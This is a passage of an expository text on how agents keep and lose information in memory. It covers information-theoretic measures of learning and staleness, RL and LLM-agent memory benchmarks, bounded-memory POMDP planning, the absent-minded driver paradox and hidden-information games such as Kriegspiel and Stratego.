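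A probe can find a belief in a network that the network does not use. The shuffling test, which *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also applied to larger language models, guards against a probe so flexible that it could fit anything, but it cannot show whether a real pattern affects the output. To find that out, researchers have to edit the supposed belief and check whether the predictions change to match, as in the Othello experiments. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that Shai and colleagues did not do this, and uses their Mess3 network for such tests because the correct prediction for any altered belief is known exactly. Its main finding is that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to favour features that fail the editing test. A probe can therefore fit almost perfectly and still have found the wrong direction in the network.

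A successful probe also does not show that the network has discarded the rest of the history. If a network stored every observation, a powerful enough probe could calculate the belief from them. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) therefore trained probes to recover the original inputs as well as the belief. If both are easy to recover, the network has not compressed its history into a belief. Transformers are under little pressure to compress their history, because they can look back at every earlier symbol in their input.

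## How memory gains information and goes out of date

In each step of the model, the agent's memory changes and then the world does. The agent can gain information about the world when its memory changes, then lose some of it when the world changes. This loss can happen without the agent forgetting anything, because part of what it remembers is no longer true. Mutual information measures both the gain and the loss.

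### Surprise and learning

The *surprise* of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability:

```
S(x) = −log₂ p(x)
```

An event that is certain to happen has a surprise of 0 bits, and heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit. Rolling a four on a fair die has a surprise of 2.58 bits, and rolling two fours in a row has twice that, because the surprises of independent events add.

An observation can be surprising without teaching the agent anything about the world. A lottery winner who knew the odds is very surprised but has learned nothing new about how the lottery works. To find out how much an observation teaches, compare the agent with an informed observer who already knows the world state. The observer's surprise comes only from noise in the senses, while the agent's also comes from not knowing the state. The difference is the most that an update can add, on average:

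```
I[Wₜ; Mₜ] − I[Wₜ; Mₜ₋₁]  ≤  I[Wₜ; (Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ)] − I[Wₜ; Mₜ₋₁]
                          =  H(Oₜ | Mₜ₋₁) − H(Oₜ | Wₜ)
                          =  agent's average surprise − observer's average surprise
```

The first line is the "no clairvoyance" limit from the start, with the old information subtracted from both sides. The second line holds because the observation depends only on the world state, so the old memory wouldn't help someone who already knew that state predict the observation. A Bayesian update reaches the limit because the belief keeps all the information about the world in the old memory and the new observation.

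In the two-state example, the agent's surprise at its first reading is always 1 bit. The observer's surprise is 0.32 bits when the sensor is right and 2.32 bits when it is wrong, averaging 0.72 bits. The agent therefore gains the difference, 0.28 bits, as before.

Now suppose someone has two coins that look the same. One is fair, and the other lands heads with probability 0.7. They pick one at random and toss it once:

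```
Not knowing the coin:   heads has probability 0.6 and surprise 0.737
                        tails has probability 0.4 and surprise 1.322
                        average: 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971 bits

Knowing the coin:       fair coin 1 bit, loaded coin 0.881 bits on average
                        average: 0.941 bits

Learned about the coin: 0.971 − 0.941 = 0.03 bits
```

Nearly all of the surprise is about this one toss, and only 0.03 bits are about which coin it is. On average, no later toss adds more information about the coin than the first, so even thirty tosses give at most 0.91 of the 1 bit needed to identify it.

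The world state W only has to include what affects what happens next. A finished toss has no effect on later ones, so we can model it as noise, even though an observer who knew the world completely, down to the motion of the thrower's hand, could predict every toss. If W did include the toss, the agent would gain 0.971 bits about the world, but most of that information would be out of date as soon as somebody picked up the coin.

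On average, the agent is at least as surprised as the observer, but in a single case it can be less surprised. If the fair coin lands heads, the observer's surprise is 1 bit and the agent's is 0.737 bits. The agent's update is correct but misleads it in this case, raising its probability for the loaded coin from 0.5 to 0.583, even though updating never loses information on average.

An agent that wants to learn should therefore look for observations that would surprise it much more than they would surprise an informed observer. In the two-state example, one sensor reading is about as surprising as one toss of the unknown coin, but the agent learns nine times as much from it. The agent would learn nothing from a screen of random static, even though the static is more surprising than either.

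### Losing information without forgetting

Memory can go out of date without changing, like a phone number in an address book. In the model, the memory Mₜ stays the same while the world changes from Wₜ to Wₜ₊₁, and the memory's information about the current state of the world falls from I[Wₜ; Mₜ] to I[Wₜ₊₁; Mₜ].

Suppose the agent in the two-state example takes one reading and then stops looking. Only the predict step of the belief update still applies:

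| Steps since the reading | Probability that the reading matches the current value | Information about the current value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.278 bits |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.096 bits |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.034 bits |
| 3 | 0.565 | 0.012 bits |

At each step, the probability moves 40 percent of the way towards 0.5, and the agent loses nearly two thirds of its remaining information. The agent must know how old the reading is to judge how far to trust it. An agent that stored "the value is 1, with probability 0.8" without noting the time would still be 80 percent confident after three steps, when it should be only 56 percent.

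If the agent keeps taking readings, its gains and losses of information eventually balance. Each reading then adds about 0.24 bits on average, and each change in the world removes the same amount. The agent has about 0.35 bits of information after a reading and about 0.12 just before the next one.

An agent's memory loses information about the current state when the world changes unpredictably, or when different states lead to the same one. For example, after someone presses a master switch that turns off every lamp, knowing which lamps were on before doesn't help the agent work out which are on now. Predictable change doesn't cause this loss. If a value flipped at every step, a single reading would stay as useful as it was at the start, because the agent could count the steps.

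### Shuffling and stacking the deck

Measuring the loss is harder when the agent acts, because the obvious measure, the information before the change minus the information after it, I[Wₜ; Mₜ] − I[Wₜ₊₁; Mₜ], can be negative. In the two-state example, it is 0.182 bits for the first step. But suppose an agent doesn't know which way a switch is set, and is about to set it to a position it has chosen at random. Its memory contains 0 bits about the switch before the action and 1 bit after it, so the measured loss is −1 bit.

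Fox, posting online as royf (2013), in *Update Then Forget*, therefore counts what the memory contains about the action as well as the world:

```
loss = I[(Wₜ, Aₜ); Mₜ] − I[Wₜ₊₁; Mₜ]
```

For the switch, this gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so the agent has lost nothing. The loss can never be negative. Given the old world state and the action, the new world state doesn't depend on the memory ("no telekinesis"), so by the data-processing inequality, the memory can't contain more about the new state than about the old state and the action together. The loss can also be written as a single quantity:

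```
loss = I[(Wₜ, Aₜ); Mₜ | Wₜ₊₁]
```

This is how much someone who can already see the new state could still learn from the memory about the old state and the action.

Fox illustrates the loss with poker. A large bet is evidence of both a strong hand and a bluffer. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally likely, and so are bluffers and cautious players. A bluffer always makes a large bet, and a cautious player does so only with a strong hand. After a large bet, the opponent is a bluffer with probability 2/3 and has a strong hand with probability 2/3. If the opponent then reveals a weak hand, they must be a bluffer. If they reveal a strong hand, the probability that they are a bluffer returns to 1/2.

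Fox guesses that a player might gain 50 bits of information about the deck during a hand, and only two or three about a stranger's personality. Shuffling makes the information about the deck useless for the next hand, but what the player has learned about the opponent's bluffing still applies.

A cheat who stacks the deck instead of shuffling it might replace 50 known bits about the old order with 100 about the new one. The obvious measure would give a loss of 50 − 100 = −50 bits. If the new order is unrelated to the old one, Fox's measure gives a loss of (50 + 100) − 100 = 50 bits, which is the information about the old order. The cheat should remember the new order only for cards that can come into play.

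*The thermodynamics of prediction* (2012) describes a similar quantity for a physical system driven by a changing external signal. The system's information about the signal's current value, minus its information about the next value, is proportional to the average work that the system dissipates while the signal changes. Memory that doesn't help to predict the signal therefore makes such a system dissipate energy.

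### Should an agent update and then forget?

Fox concludes that an ideal agent should update on new evidence and then forget it, because the update is about the present and the evidence is about a past that matters less and less. This reasoning doesn't apply to facts that are still true but out of sight, such as where a car is parked.

The commenter Shmi asked how this fits with Fox's remark that people can use old data to examine their faulty reasoning. A card player who forgets the discarded cards and later finds a mistake in their beliefs about the deck can't go back and correct it. Fox replied that the rule is for a perfect agent, and that people shouldn't follow it because they update poorly and need the original data. Another commenter, timtyler, argued that even ideal agents should store a somewhat compressed version of everything they sense, although this often takes too many resources.

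In the two-state example, suppose an agent wrongly assumes that the value never changes, and sees five 1s followed by five 0s. Under that assumption the readings cancel out, and its belief returns to 0.5. It then learns that the value flips with probability 0.2 at each step. If it kept the readings, it can redo the update with the correct rule and conclude that the value is now 0 with probability 0.92. If it kept only the belief, it can't redo the update, because the same 0.5 could have come from no readings.

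Fox's rule is therefore right for an agent whose assumptions are correct, or whose belief already covers the ways they could be wrong. Any other agent may need the raw evidence to correct its own mistakes. But keeping this evidence takes up storage, and the agent may mistakenly act on old evidence. Experiments with AI agents have found that some are misled by old information they kept, while others damage their memory by rewriting it.

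### Learning to overwrite

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov et al., 2026) tests whether agents can learn to replace old information. In its Endless T-Maze, an agent walks down a series of corridors and must turn left or right at the end of each. A cue shows the correct direction, but only at the start of the corridor. Each new corridor has a new cue, which makes the old one useless.

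They trained five kinds of agent. The LSTM is a recurrent network (one that updates a running memory at each step) with a learned "forget gate" that controls how much of the old memory to keep. In Fast and Forgetful Memory, old traces fade exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory adjusts which parts of a matrix to strengthen or weaken. The other two were a transformer and a network with no memory. These are their success rates in corridors of ten steps, or of random lengths up to ten:

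| Agent | One corridor, fixed length | Ten corridors, fixed length | One corridor, random length | Ten corridors, random length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fast and Forgetful Memory | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Stable Hadamard Memory | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| No memory | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

With one corridor, the agent only has to remember a cue. The transformer couldn't do this reliably, so its failure with ten corridors doesn't show whether it can overwrite an old cue. Fast and Forgetful Memory is more informative, because it failed at overwriting only when the corridors varied in length. In the two-state example, information fades at a steady rate, but a cue in the maze is fully useful until the turn and useless afterwards. A memory that fades gradually can work if the turn always comes at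 the same time. Otherwise the agent has to forget the old cue in response to the new one.

Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its forget gate. A simpler recurrent network without gates did much worse, which supports this. However, a follow-up paper, *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), reports that S5, a network without a forget gate, also succeeded at least 80 percent of the time in all sixteen versions of the maze. So did the paper's own design, also called ALER. It adds ten memory slots to an LSTM and can overwrite one slot at a time. After training on ten-step corridors, ALER always succeeded in thirty-step ones, while the plain LSTM always failed.

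The follow-up also includes mazes where overwriting is the wrong response. Some have a rune on the floor that reverses the cue, so the agent has to keep the old cue and transform it. In another version, a rune can restore the original cue after several reversals, so the agent has to remember both the original cue and the current direction. ALER and S5 succeeded in 99 percent of these episodes and the LSTM in 81 percent.

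Every agent in the first paper scored zero on a harder task, in which the agent has to fetch three coloured cubes from a five-by-five grid in a given order of colours. The cubes sometimes jump to new places, and the agent sees where they are only at certain moments, such as when one jumps. Three of the agents had a perfect score with a single cube.

### Old facts left in view

Language-model agents often store their memories as text and search them for relevant entries. If they keep everything, the search may return an outdated entry. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53 percent of questions, because the old and new versions match the question about equally well.

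Outdated statements can mislead a language model even when the current one is listed first. Murshed compared two memory systems that returned the same statement in first place for all 468 test questions. One had deleted the old versions, while the other listed them lower down. A language model that read the results answered 98.3 percent of questions correctly with the first system and 32.7 percent with the second. Another model answered 97.9 and 68.4 percent correctly. When each statement came with its year, the gap disappeared for one model and shrank to 1.5 points for the other. An agent can therefore keep old facts fairly safely if it also stores reliable dates for them.

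In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) found that labels showing the order of events don't always help this much. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the statements were the latest version of a fact and three unrelated facts, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated fact with the old version cut accuracy to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5 and 87.8 percent for the newer and larger Qwen3. In every error, the model gave the outdated answer. One likely reason is that the updates were false in the real world. For example, one update named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* in place of the real author, Beaumarchais. The models may have preferred the old version because they already knew it, rather than because they misunderstood the order.

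An outdated fact is harder to recognise when nothing directly contradicts it. In one scenario from Chao and colleagues, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, then asks for help planning the week's commute. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 percent of all their questions correctly. One memory system usually found the new information, but when it recalled an entry made obsolete by that information, it marked the entry for updating only 3.3 percent of the time.

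Chao and colleagues built a system that selects which old entries to retire as soon as new information arrives. With GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised the score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. Most of the improvement came from questions that were about the old situation or were worded as if it still held. On requests like the one about the commute, which mention neither the bicycle nor the leg, the system still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

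### When rewriting does the damage

These results favour updating over keeping everything, but only if the agent updates well. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that summarise their experience as general lessons and keep revising them. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to the same puzzles, revising its notes after each one. By the tenth round, it could solve only 52.6 percent of the puzzles.

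Repeated rewriting caused the damage by dropping details and the conditions under which a lesson applied. The solutions were not the cause, because a model that wrote its lessons from all of them at once still solved every puzzle. Newer models had a similar problem when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 solved 78 percent of a larger set of puzzles without memory. With memory, it reached 80 percent at its best but fell to 68 percent after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 also declined, from 58 to 48 percent, but stayed above the 40 percent it scored without memory.

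When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping raw records and summarising them, the agents mostly kept the records. These agents were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise every time. This supports Shmi's objection, since these agents update poorly and do better with the original data. But the records keep growing, so an agent that runs for long enough can't look at them all at once.

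An agent can also store both short lessons and links to the records they came from, as in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026). In one case, another memory system had stored the wrong lesson that a task was finished once an object was next to a lit lamp, although the original record showed otherwise. An agent that can check the record could notice such a mistake.

Across eight sets of tasks, the agent scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons and links. The links also reduced how often it failed at tasks it could usually do without memory, from 6.5 to 4.5 percent. In the three sets of benchmarks where Lee and colleagues measured how often the agent opened the records, it did so in 22 percent of runs on easy tasks and 44 percent on hard ones. Most of the time it worked from the lessons alone, so it didn't have to reread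 the evidence at every step.

### Storing the alternatives

An agent can also make its memory easier to correct by recording how uncertain each belief is. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose requests to an online service time out several times. If the agent stores "the service has failed", it will avoid the service and never find out that the problem was a temporary limit on requests. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations with a probability for each, so the agent has a reason to try again.

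When new evidence supports an explanation, BeliefMem raises its probability:

```
new p = 1 − (1 − old p) × (1 − strength of the evidence)
```

For example, evidence with a strength of 0.5 raises a probability from 0.7 to 0.85. The language model estimates the strength, and no probability can exceed 0.99. If the evidence supports a rival explanation, the old explanation's probability drops to 0.25.

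Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agent completed 59.9 percent of them, compared with 54.0 percent for the best rival system and 22.4 percent for an agent without memory. When BeliefMem stored only the most likely explanation, the completion rate fell to 28.7 percent. When it stored all the explanations but hid their probabilities from the agent, the rate fell only to 51.8 percent, so most of the benefit came from having the alternatives, even without their probabilities. The researchers also planted 102 wrong entries and then gave the system a mixture of correct and misleading evidence. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of these entries as a version that stored a single conclusion.

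These probabilities are not strictly a belief state, because those of rival explanations don't have to add up to 1. The formula also treats each piece of evidence as independent, so three timeouts during the same ten-minute outage would count three times, though they are hardly more informative than one. The drop to 0.25 ignores how much evidence supported the old explanation. That is reasonable if the world changes often, as in the two-state example, where a single 0 outweighs a long run of 1s. But if the value never changed, a single 0 after five 1s would lower the belief only from 0.999 to 0.996.

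BeliefMem also has no predict step. As an entry gets older, the system becomes less likely to retrieve it, but the probability stored with it stays the same. An agent that retrieves a month-old entry about a timeout will see the same probability as on the day the entry was stored.

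## When memory is too small for the belief

An exact belief can be too large to store. An agent with limited memory then has to discard part of it, and which part it can do without depends on how it will use the rest.

### Two limits and three constraints

Fox and Tishby (2012), in *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs*, studied this problem in worlds that the agent's actions do not affect, such as a horse race watched by someone betting on it. At each step, the agent forms a new memory state from its old memory and its latest observation. Its memory can carry at most R_M bits from one step to the next, and it can take in at most R_S bits from each observation.

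In this model the memory state also stands for the action, so d(w, m) is the cost of being in memory state m when the world is in state w. The agent needs a memory rule q that solves the following problem, with every quantity averaged over the steps:

```
Minimise     d(Wₜ, Mₜ)

subject to   I[(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ); Mₜ]   ≤  R_M + R_S    everything in the new memory
             I[Mₜ₋₁; Mₜ | Oₜ]    ≤  R_M          what only the old memory can supply
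             I[Oₜ; Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁]    ≤  R_S          what only the observation can supply
```

The two channels have three constraints because the old memory and the new observation share information. In the two-state example, each reading agrees with the previous one 60.8 percent of the time, so an agent that remembers the previous reading already has 0.034 bits of information about the next. If the agent always replaces its memory with the latest reading, the new memory holds 1 bit, of which 0.966 bits can come only from the sensor. The other 0.034 bits can come from either the old memory or the sensor.

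### Why one step is easy and a sequence is not

If everything before the last step is fixed, finding the best rule for that step is a convex problem. The cost is linear in the probabilities that make up q, and the information terms curve upwards, so a mixture of two rules never does worse than the average of the two. An algorithm that keeps lowering the total therefore reaches the single minimum, and Fox and Tishby give one that does.

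A sequence of steps does not have this shape. Suppose a hotel guest hears the code for the front door in the morning and will need it at night. Memorising the code is pointless if the guest will forget it by lunchtime, and trying to retain it past lunchtime is pointless if the guest never memorised it. The guest must do both to get through the door, so changing only one habit doesn't help. The guest is stuck in a *local optimum*, a plan that no single change can improve even though a better plan exists. Fox and Tishby's problem has many local optima. Fox's thesis describes a similar trap, in which an agent has no reason to attend to information it won't use, but can't use the information without attending to it.

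Fox and Tishby's algorithm sweeps forward through the steps to work out how the memory and the world will be related at each one. It then sweeps backward and improves each step's rule, taking the later steps into account. The objective it minimizes never rises, but the algorithm can end in a local optimum. Fox and Tishby got much better results by first solving the problem with a high penalty on information, then lowering the penalty gradually and starting each run from the previous solution.

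### Remembering or looking again

Their first simulation ran the two-state example for 30 steps with a one-bit memory and a penalty whenever the memory did not match the world. A lower penalty always required more information, but the agent could get the same penalty with more memory and less sensing, or with less memory and more sensing.

To illustrate this exchange, suppose a simpler agent can read its sensor only at every other step. If it keeps each reading until the next one, its memory matches the world 80 percent of the time when the reading is new and 68 percent one step later, for an average of 74 percent. An agent that carries nothing over has to guess between readings and would need a reading at 80 percent of the steps to match that average, so remembering saves three of every eight readings. Fox also found that the best policy for a limited agent can be periodic, so a repeating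 schedule may beat any rule that stays the same at every step.

The second simulation was a betting problem with three horses and ten races. Each horse has a hidden fitness of 1, 2 or 3, which can rise or fall by one between races, each with probability 0.1. A horse with fitness f wins with probability proportional to eᶠ, so when horses with fitness 3, 2 and 1 race each other, they win 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. Before each race, the gambler sees only the result of a side race between two of the horses, chosen at random. The gambler remembers an estimated fitness for each horse and divides the stakes accordingly. The trade-off between memory and sensing was less regular here, because two combinations could allow the same loss when a combination halfway between them did not.

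### When memory changes a decision

In the two-state example, a longer memory doesn't help an agent that only has to guess the state, because the agent can never predict the state with a probability above 0.755, and the sensor is right with probability 0.8. Memory does help if the state persists with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8. After a long run of 1s, the agent predicts state 1 with probability 0.93. A single 0 lowers its belief in state 1 only to 0.78, so it should keep guessing 1 and treat the 0 as a probable error. A second consecutive 0 lowers the belief to 0.43, and the agent should change its guess. With this sensor, memory starts to affect the guess when the persistence exceeds 0.84, because only then can the predicted probability exceed 0.8.

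Even when the guess stays the same, the agent's confidence can matter. Suppose a gambler in the original example can bet on the hidden state at even odds after each reading, and puts a share b of the money on 1 and the rest on 0, where b is the belief that the state is 1. In the long run, the gambler's money doubles once for every bit of information about the state. A gambler who remembers only the latest reading has 0.28 bits per bet, so the money typically grows by 21 percent per bet. A gambler with the full belief typically gains about 28 percent per bet, and after 30 bets has more than four times as much money as the first, although both would always guess the same state.

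### Controllers with a fixed number of states

A *finite-state controller* is an agent whose memory has a fixed number of states, often drawn as the nodes of a graph. Each node has an action, and each observation leads from one node to the next. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, point out that such an agent can remember something from arbitrarily far back, but can't remember many things at once. The best policy for the tiger problem needs only five nodes. Three are for listening, and they record whether the left and right reports are even, left is ahead by one, or right is ahead by one. The other two are for opening a door.

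Four nodes are enough to make memory useful in the two-state example with a persistence of 0.95. The nodes are "sure of 0", "leaning to 0", "leaning to 1" and "sure of 1", and each reading moves the agent one place towards the value it shows. The agent then guesses correctly 87.6 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if it uses only the latest reading. A one-bit memory can't improve on the latest reading, because one that sometimes keeps its old value when a reading contradicts it is right less often than one that always copies the reading.

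Evaluating a controller is easy, because its current node and the world state together have the Markov property. But Meuleau and colleagues proved that finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard, since it amounts to finding the best memoryless policy for an agent that can see its own node.

Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, proved a lower limit on how much performance an agent loses when its memory is small. This minimum loss depends on how often the right action is in question, how much a wrong action hurts performance, and how much doubt remains after the agent uses its memory and current observation. The agent needs no memory if the current observation alone determines the right action.

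In one of their examples, an agent has to name its position on a ring of K places as it moves around at random. At each step, it sees its position with probability q, and otherwise sees only how far it has just moved. A correct answer earns 1 point, and each payoff counts γ times as much as the one before. If the sensor makes no errors and 2ᴮ divides K, the smallest possible loss with B bits of memory is:

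```
loss = γ(1 − q) / (1 − γ) × (1 − 2ᴮ / K)
```

With eight places, q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an agent with enough memory earns 10 points. An agent without memory loses 3.9 of them. One bit of memory reduces the loss to 3.4, two bits to 2.25 and three bits to zero. The third bit recovers more points than the first two combined, because each extra bit doubles the number of places the agent can distinguish.

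An agent with too little memory has to use one memory state for several histories. According to *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), histories can share a memory state without much loss exactly when a single action is nearly the best for all of them. Checking the histories in pairs isn't enough. Suppose a host has to remember which of three guests is coming to dinner. One eats fish or beef, another beef or pasta, and the third pasta or fish. Any two of them share a dish, but no dish suits all three. Deciding whether a given number of memory states is enough is NP-complete.

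The paper also tested a memory system for language models that separates memories only when they call for different answers. In long conversations, it retrieved 83 percent of the evidence needed, compared with 66 percent for retrieval based on similar descriptions.

This rule about sharing covers only a single decision. Two histories that call for the same action now may call for different ones later, so the memory must also hold enough information to be updated correctly. Kutay and colleagues designed controllers with both requirements in mind and tested them on eleven standard problems. In one, where a shuttle travels between two space stations, a controller with eight memory states earned as much as an agent using the full belief (32.9 points), while an agent that used the same amount of memory to store its most recent observations earned nothing. In 4x5x2, a maze-like problem, a controller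 with sixteen states earned 0.60 points, against 2.08 for the full belief.

### Perfect recall and the absent-minded driver

An agent has *perfect recall* if, whenever it makes a decision, it remembers everything it knew and did at its earlier decisions. This is different from perfect information. A poker player with a flawless memory has perfect recall but can't see the other players' hands. Most finite-state controllers lack perfect recall, because different pasts can lead to the same node.

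*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes ordinary forgetfulness from *absent-mindedness*, in which an agent can't remember whether it has already made a decision. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example. A driver sits in a bar planning the trip home, which requires taking the second motorway exit. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, and beyond the second there is only a motel.

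| What the driver does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 0 |
| Leaves at the second exit | 4 |
| Passes both | 1 |

The exits look the same, and at each one the driver can't remember whether there has been another. One bit of memory would be enough to get home, but Piccione and Rubinstein rule out notes and other aids. A fixed plan therefore has to be the same at both exits. Always leaving pays 0, and always continuing pays 1. Suppose the driver instead continues with probability p at each exit:

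```
average payoff = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²
highest at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3
```

The driver has to randomise separately at each exit, because picking one of the two fixed plans at random in the bar would give an expected payoff of at most 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell with showing in 1957 that randomising at each decision can beat every fixed plan only if the agent is absent-minded.

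### Should the driver change the plan on the road?

Suppose the driver can't randomise and has decided to continue. On reaching an exit, the driver reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving would give an average payoff of 2, while continuing would give 1. Leaving now looks better, although the driver has learned nothing unexpected and still wants the same things. But a driver who leaves at every exit must be at the first one, where leaving gives 0, so continuing looks better again.

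Randomising doesn't remove the problem. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so three fifths of the exits the driver comes to are first exits. With that belief, and assuming that any change would also apply at a later exit, the driver calculates:

```
payoff = 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

keep p = 2/3:       1.6
switch to p = 1/3:  1.8
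```

Switching looks better by 0.2 points, but a driver who used p = 1/3 on every trip would average only 1. The only value of p that a driver would keep after this kind of review is 4/9, which averages 1.19, less than the original plan's 1.33.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accepted that planning in the bar differs from acting at an exit, but denied that there was a paradox. They argued that the driver controls only the current exit and should take the behaviour at the other exit as given. If the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving and continuing at this one both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so there is no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had made a similar suggestion, but did not think it was the only reasonable view. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they asked why a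 driver should regard a change of mind as a single event when exactly the same situation may come up again.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argued that the paradox comes from the model, because an information set should never contain two decisions on the same path. He instead treated the driver as two separate agents, either of whom might act first. The original plan is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing alone. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that this game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which no single absent-minded driver could achieve.

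A simpler reply is to keep to the plan because it was the best plan. Wei Dai, in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asked why Aumann and colleagues hadn't considered a driver who remembers or recalculates the plan at each exit and carries it out. Dai noted that when the driver can't randomise, both fixed plans can fail their test, although one is clearly better than the other. Whether the plan is to continue or to leave, doing the opposite this once looks better.

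Readers of the post found where the driver's calculation goes wrong. Out of nine trips with the original plan, on average three end at the first exit, two at the second and four at the motel, for a total of 12 points, or 4/3 per trip. But the six trips that go past the first exit also reach the second, so averaging over all fifteen visits to exits counts their payoffs twice and gives 24/15, or 1.6. By choosing p to maximise this average, the driver gives too much weight to long trips.

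Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe two consistent ways for the driver to reason on the road. The driver can count every exit visited and treat the decision as affecting only the current exit, or count each trip once and treat the decision as applying at both exits. Neither method gives the driver a reason to change the original plan. The apparent reason to change it comes from counting every exit while also assuming that the decision applies at both.

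This seems to settle what the driver should do, and Piccione and Rubinstein had already accepted that he should follow the original plan. But they doubted that game theory could identify one correct way to reason at the exit, because the standard model doesn't specify whether a driver already on the road can still change what he will do later.

Software can face the driver's problem by design. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a recommendation program running on many phones that cannot communicate during the day. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all the users see the same content and the designers learn very little, so each copy should randomise. Finding the best plan for an agent with imperfect recall is NP-hard in general. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tried several methods on 61 such problems, and a commercial solver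 that looks for the best plan failed on all but tiny ones. Faster methods look for a plan that no single change of action would improve, which is the test Aumann and colleagues proposed, but such a plan can still be worse than the best one.

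## Games in which the position is hidden

Chess players can rebuild the position from memory because they see each other's moves. Several variants of chess hide those moves. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, trace the first, *Kriegspiel*, to 1899. It is named after a war game that the Prussian army used for training. Each player has a board with only their own pieces on it, and an umpire keeps the full position on a third board.

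When a player attempts an illegal move, the umpire says so and the player tries again. The umpire also announces captures and the direction of any check. Under one common set of rules, the opponent doesn't hear about failed attempts, so a player can use them to search for hidden pieces. If the umpire refuses a rook's move along a column, either a piece is in the way or the move would leave the player's own king in check.

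*Fog of War chess*, also called dark chess, dates from 1989 and is now much more popular. The website chess.com listed 19,150 active players in April 2025. A computer shows each player their own pieces and every square those pieces can legally move to, and hides the rest of the board. If an enemy piece blocks a pawn, the player can tell that the square is occupied, but usually not by which piece.

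| | Ordinary chess | Kriegspiel | Fog of War chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a player sees | Every piece | Their own pieces | Their own pieces and the squares these can move to |
| Legal moves | Known | Found by trial | Known |
| Attack on the king | Visible | The umpire announces it | No warning |
| How to win | Checkmate | Checkmate | Capture the king |

In two-player Texas hold'em poker, each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear between rounds of betting. A player wins by having the better hand at the end, or by betting until the other gives up. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board and wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. The opponent sees where the pieces stand but not which one is the Flag, which are Bombs and which have a high rank. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn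 what the two pieces are, and usually the lower-ranking one leaves the board.

The number of possibilities a player faces differs enormously between these games. The figure for Stratego comes from *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025).

| Game | What the opponent hides | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player Texas hold'em | Two cards | 1,225 before any shared cards appear |
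| Fog of War chess | The pieces out of view | 17,264 on average in one test, often a million, at most 2 billion or more |
| Stratego | The types of 40 pieces | More than 10³³ at the start |

In Fog of War chess, the number of possible positions can rise from hundreds to millions and fall back within a few moves. Zhang and Sandholm get the 2 billion from a position in which the pawns are locked together across the middle of the board and neither side can see past them. The opponent's other eight pieces can then be almost anywhere on their first three rows. There are 12 × 12 ways to place the two bishops, one on each colour, and about 13 million ways to place the rest. Players seldom reach such a position, because both are trying to see more.

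### A belief that depends on the other player

In the tiger problem, the tiger doesn't choose its door, so the rules governing the world and the agent's senses determine what the agent should believe. Those rules are not enough when an opponent hides something on purpose, as the game of *matching pennies* shows.

Two players, a hider and a guesser, each put down a coin. The guesser wins 1 point from the hider if the coins match and loses 1 point if they differ. If the hider's coin is in plain view, the guesser copies it and wins every time. Now suppose the hider covers the coin, and shows heads with probability p:

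```
guesser's average payoff from heads:   p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
guesser's average payoff from tails:   (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
```

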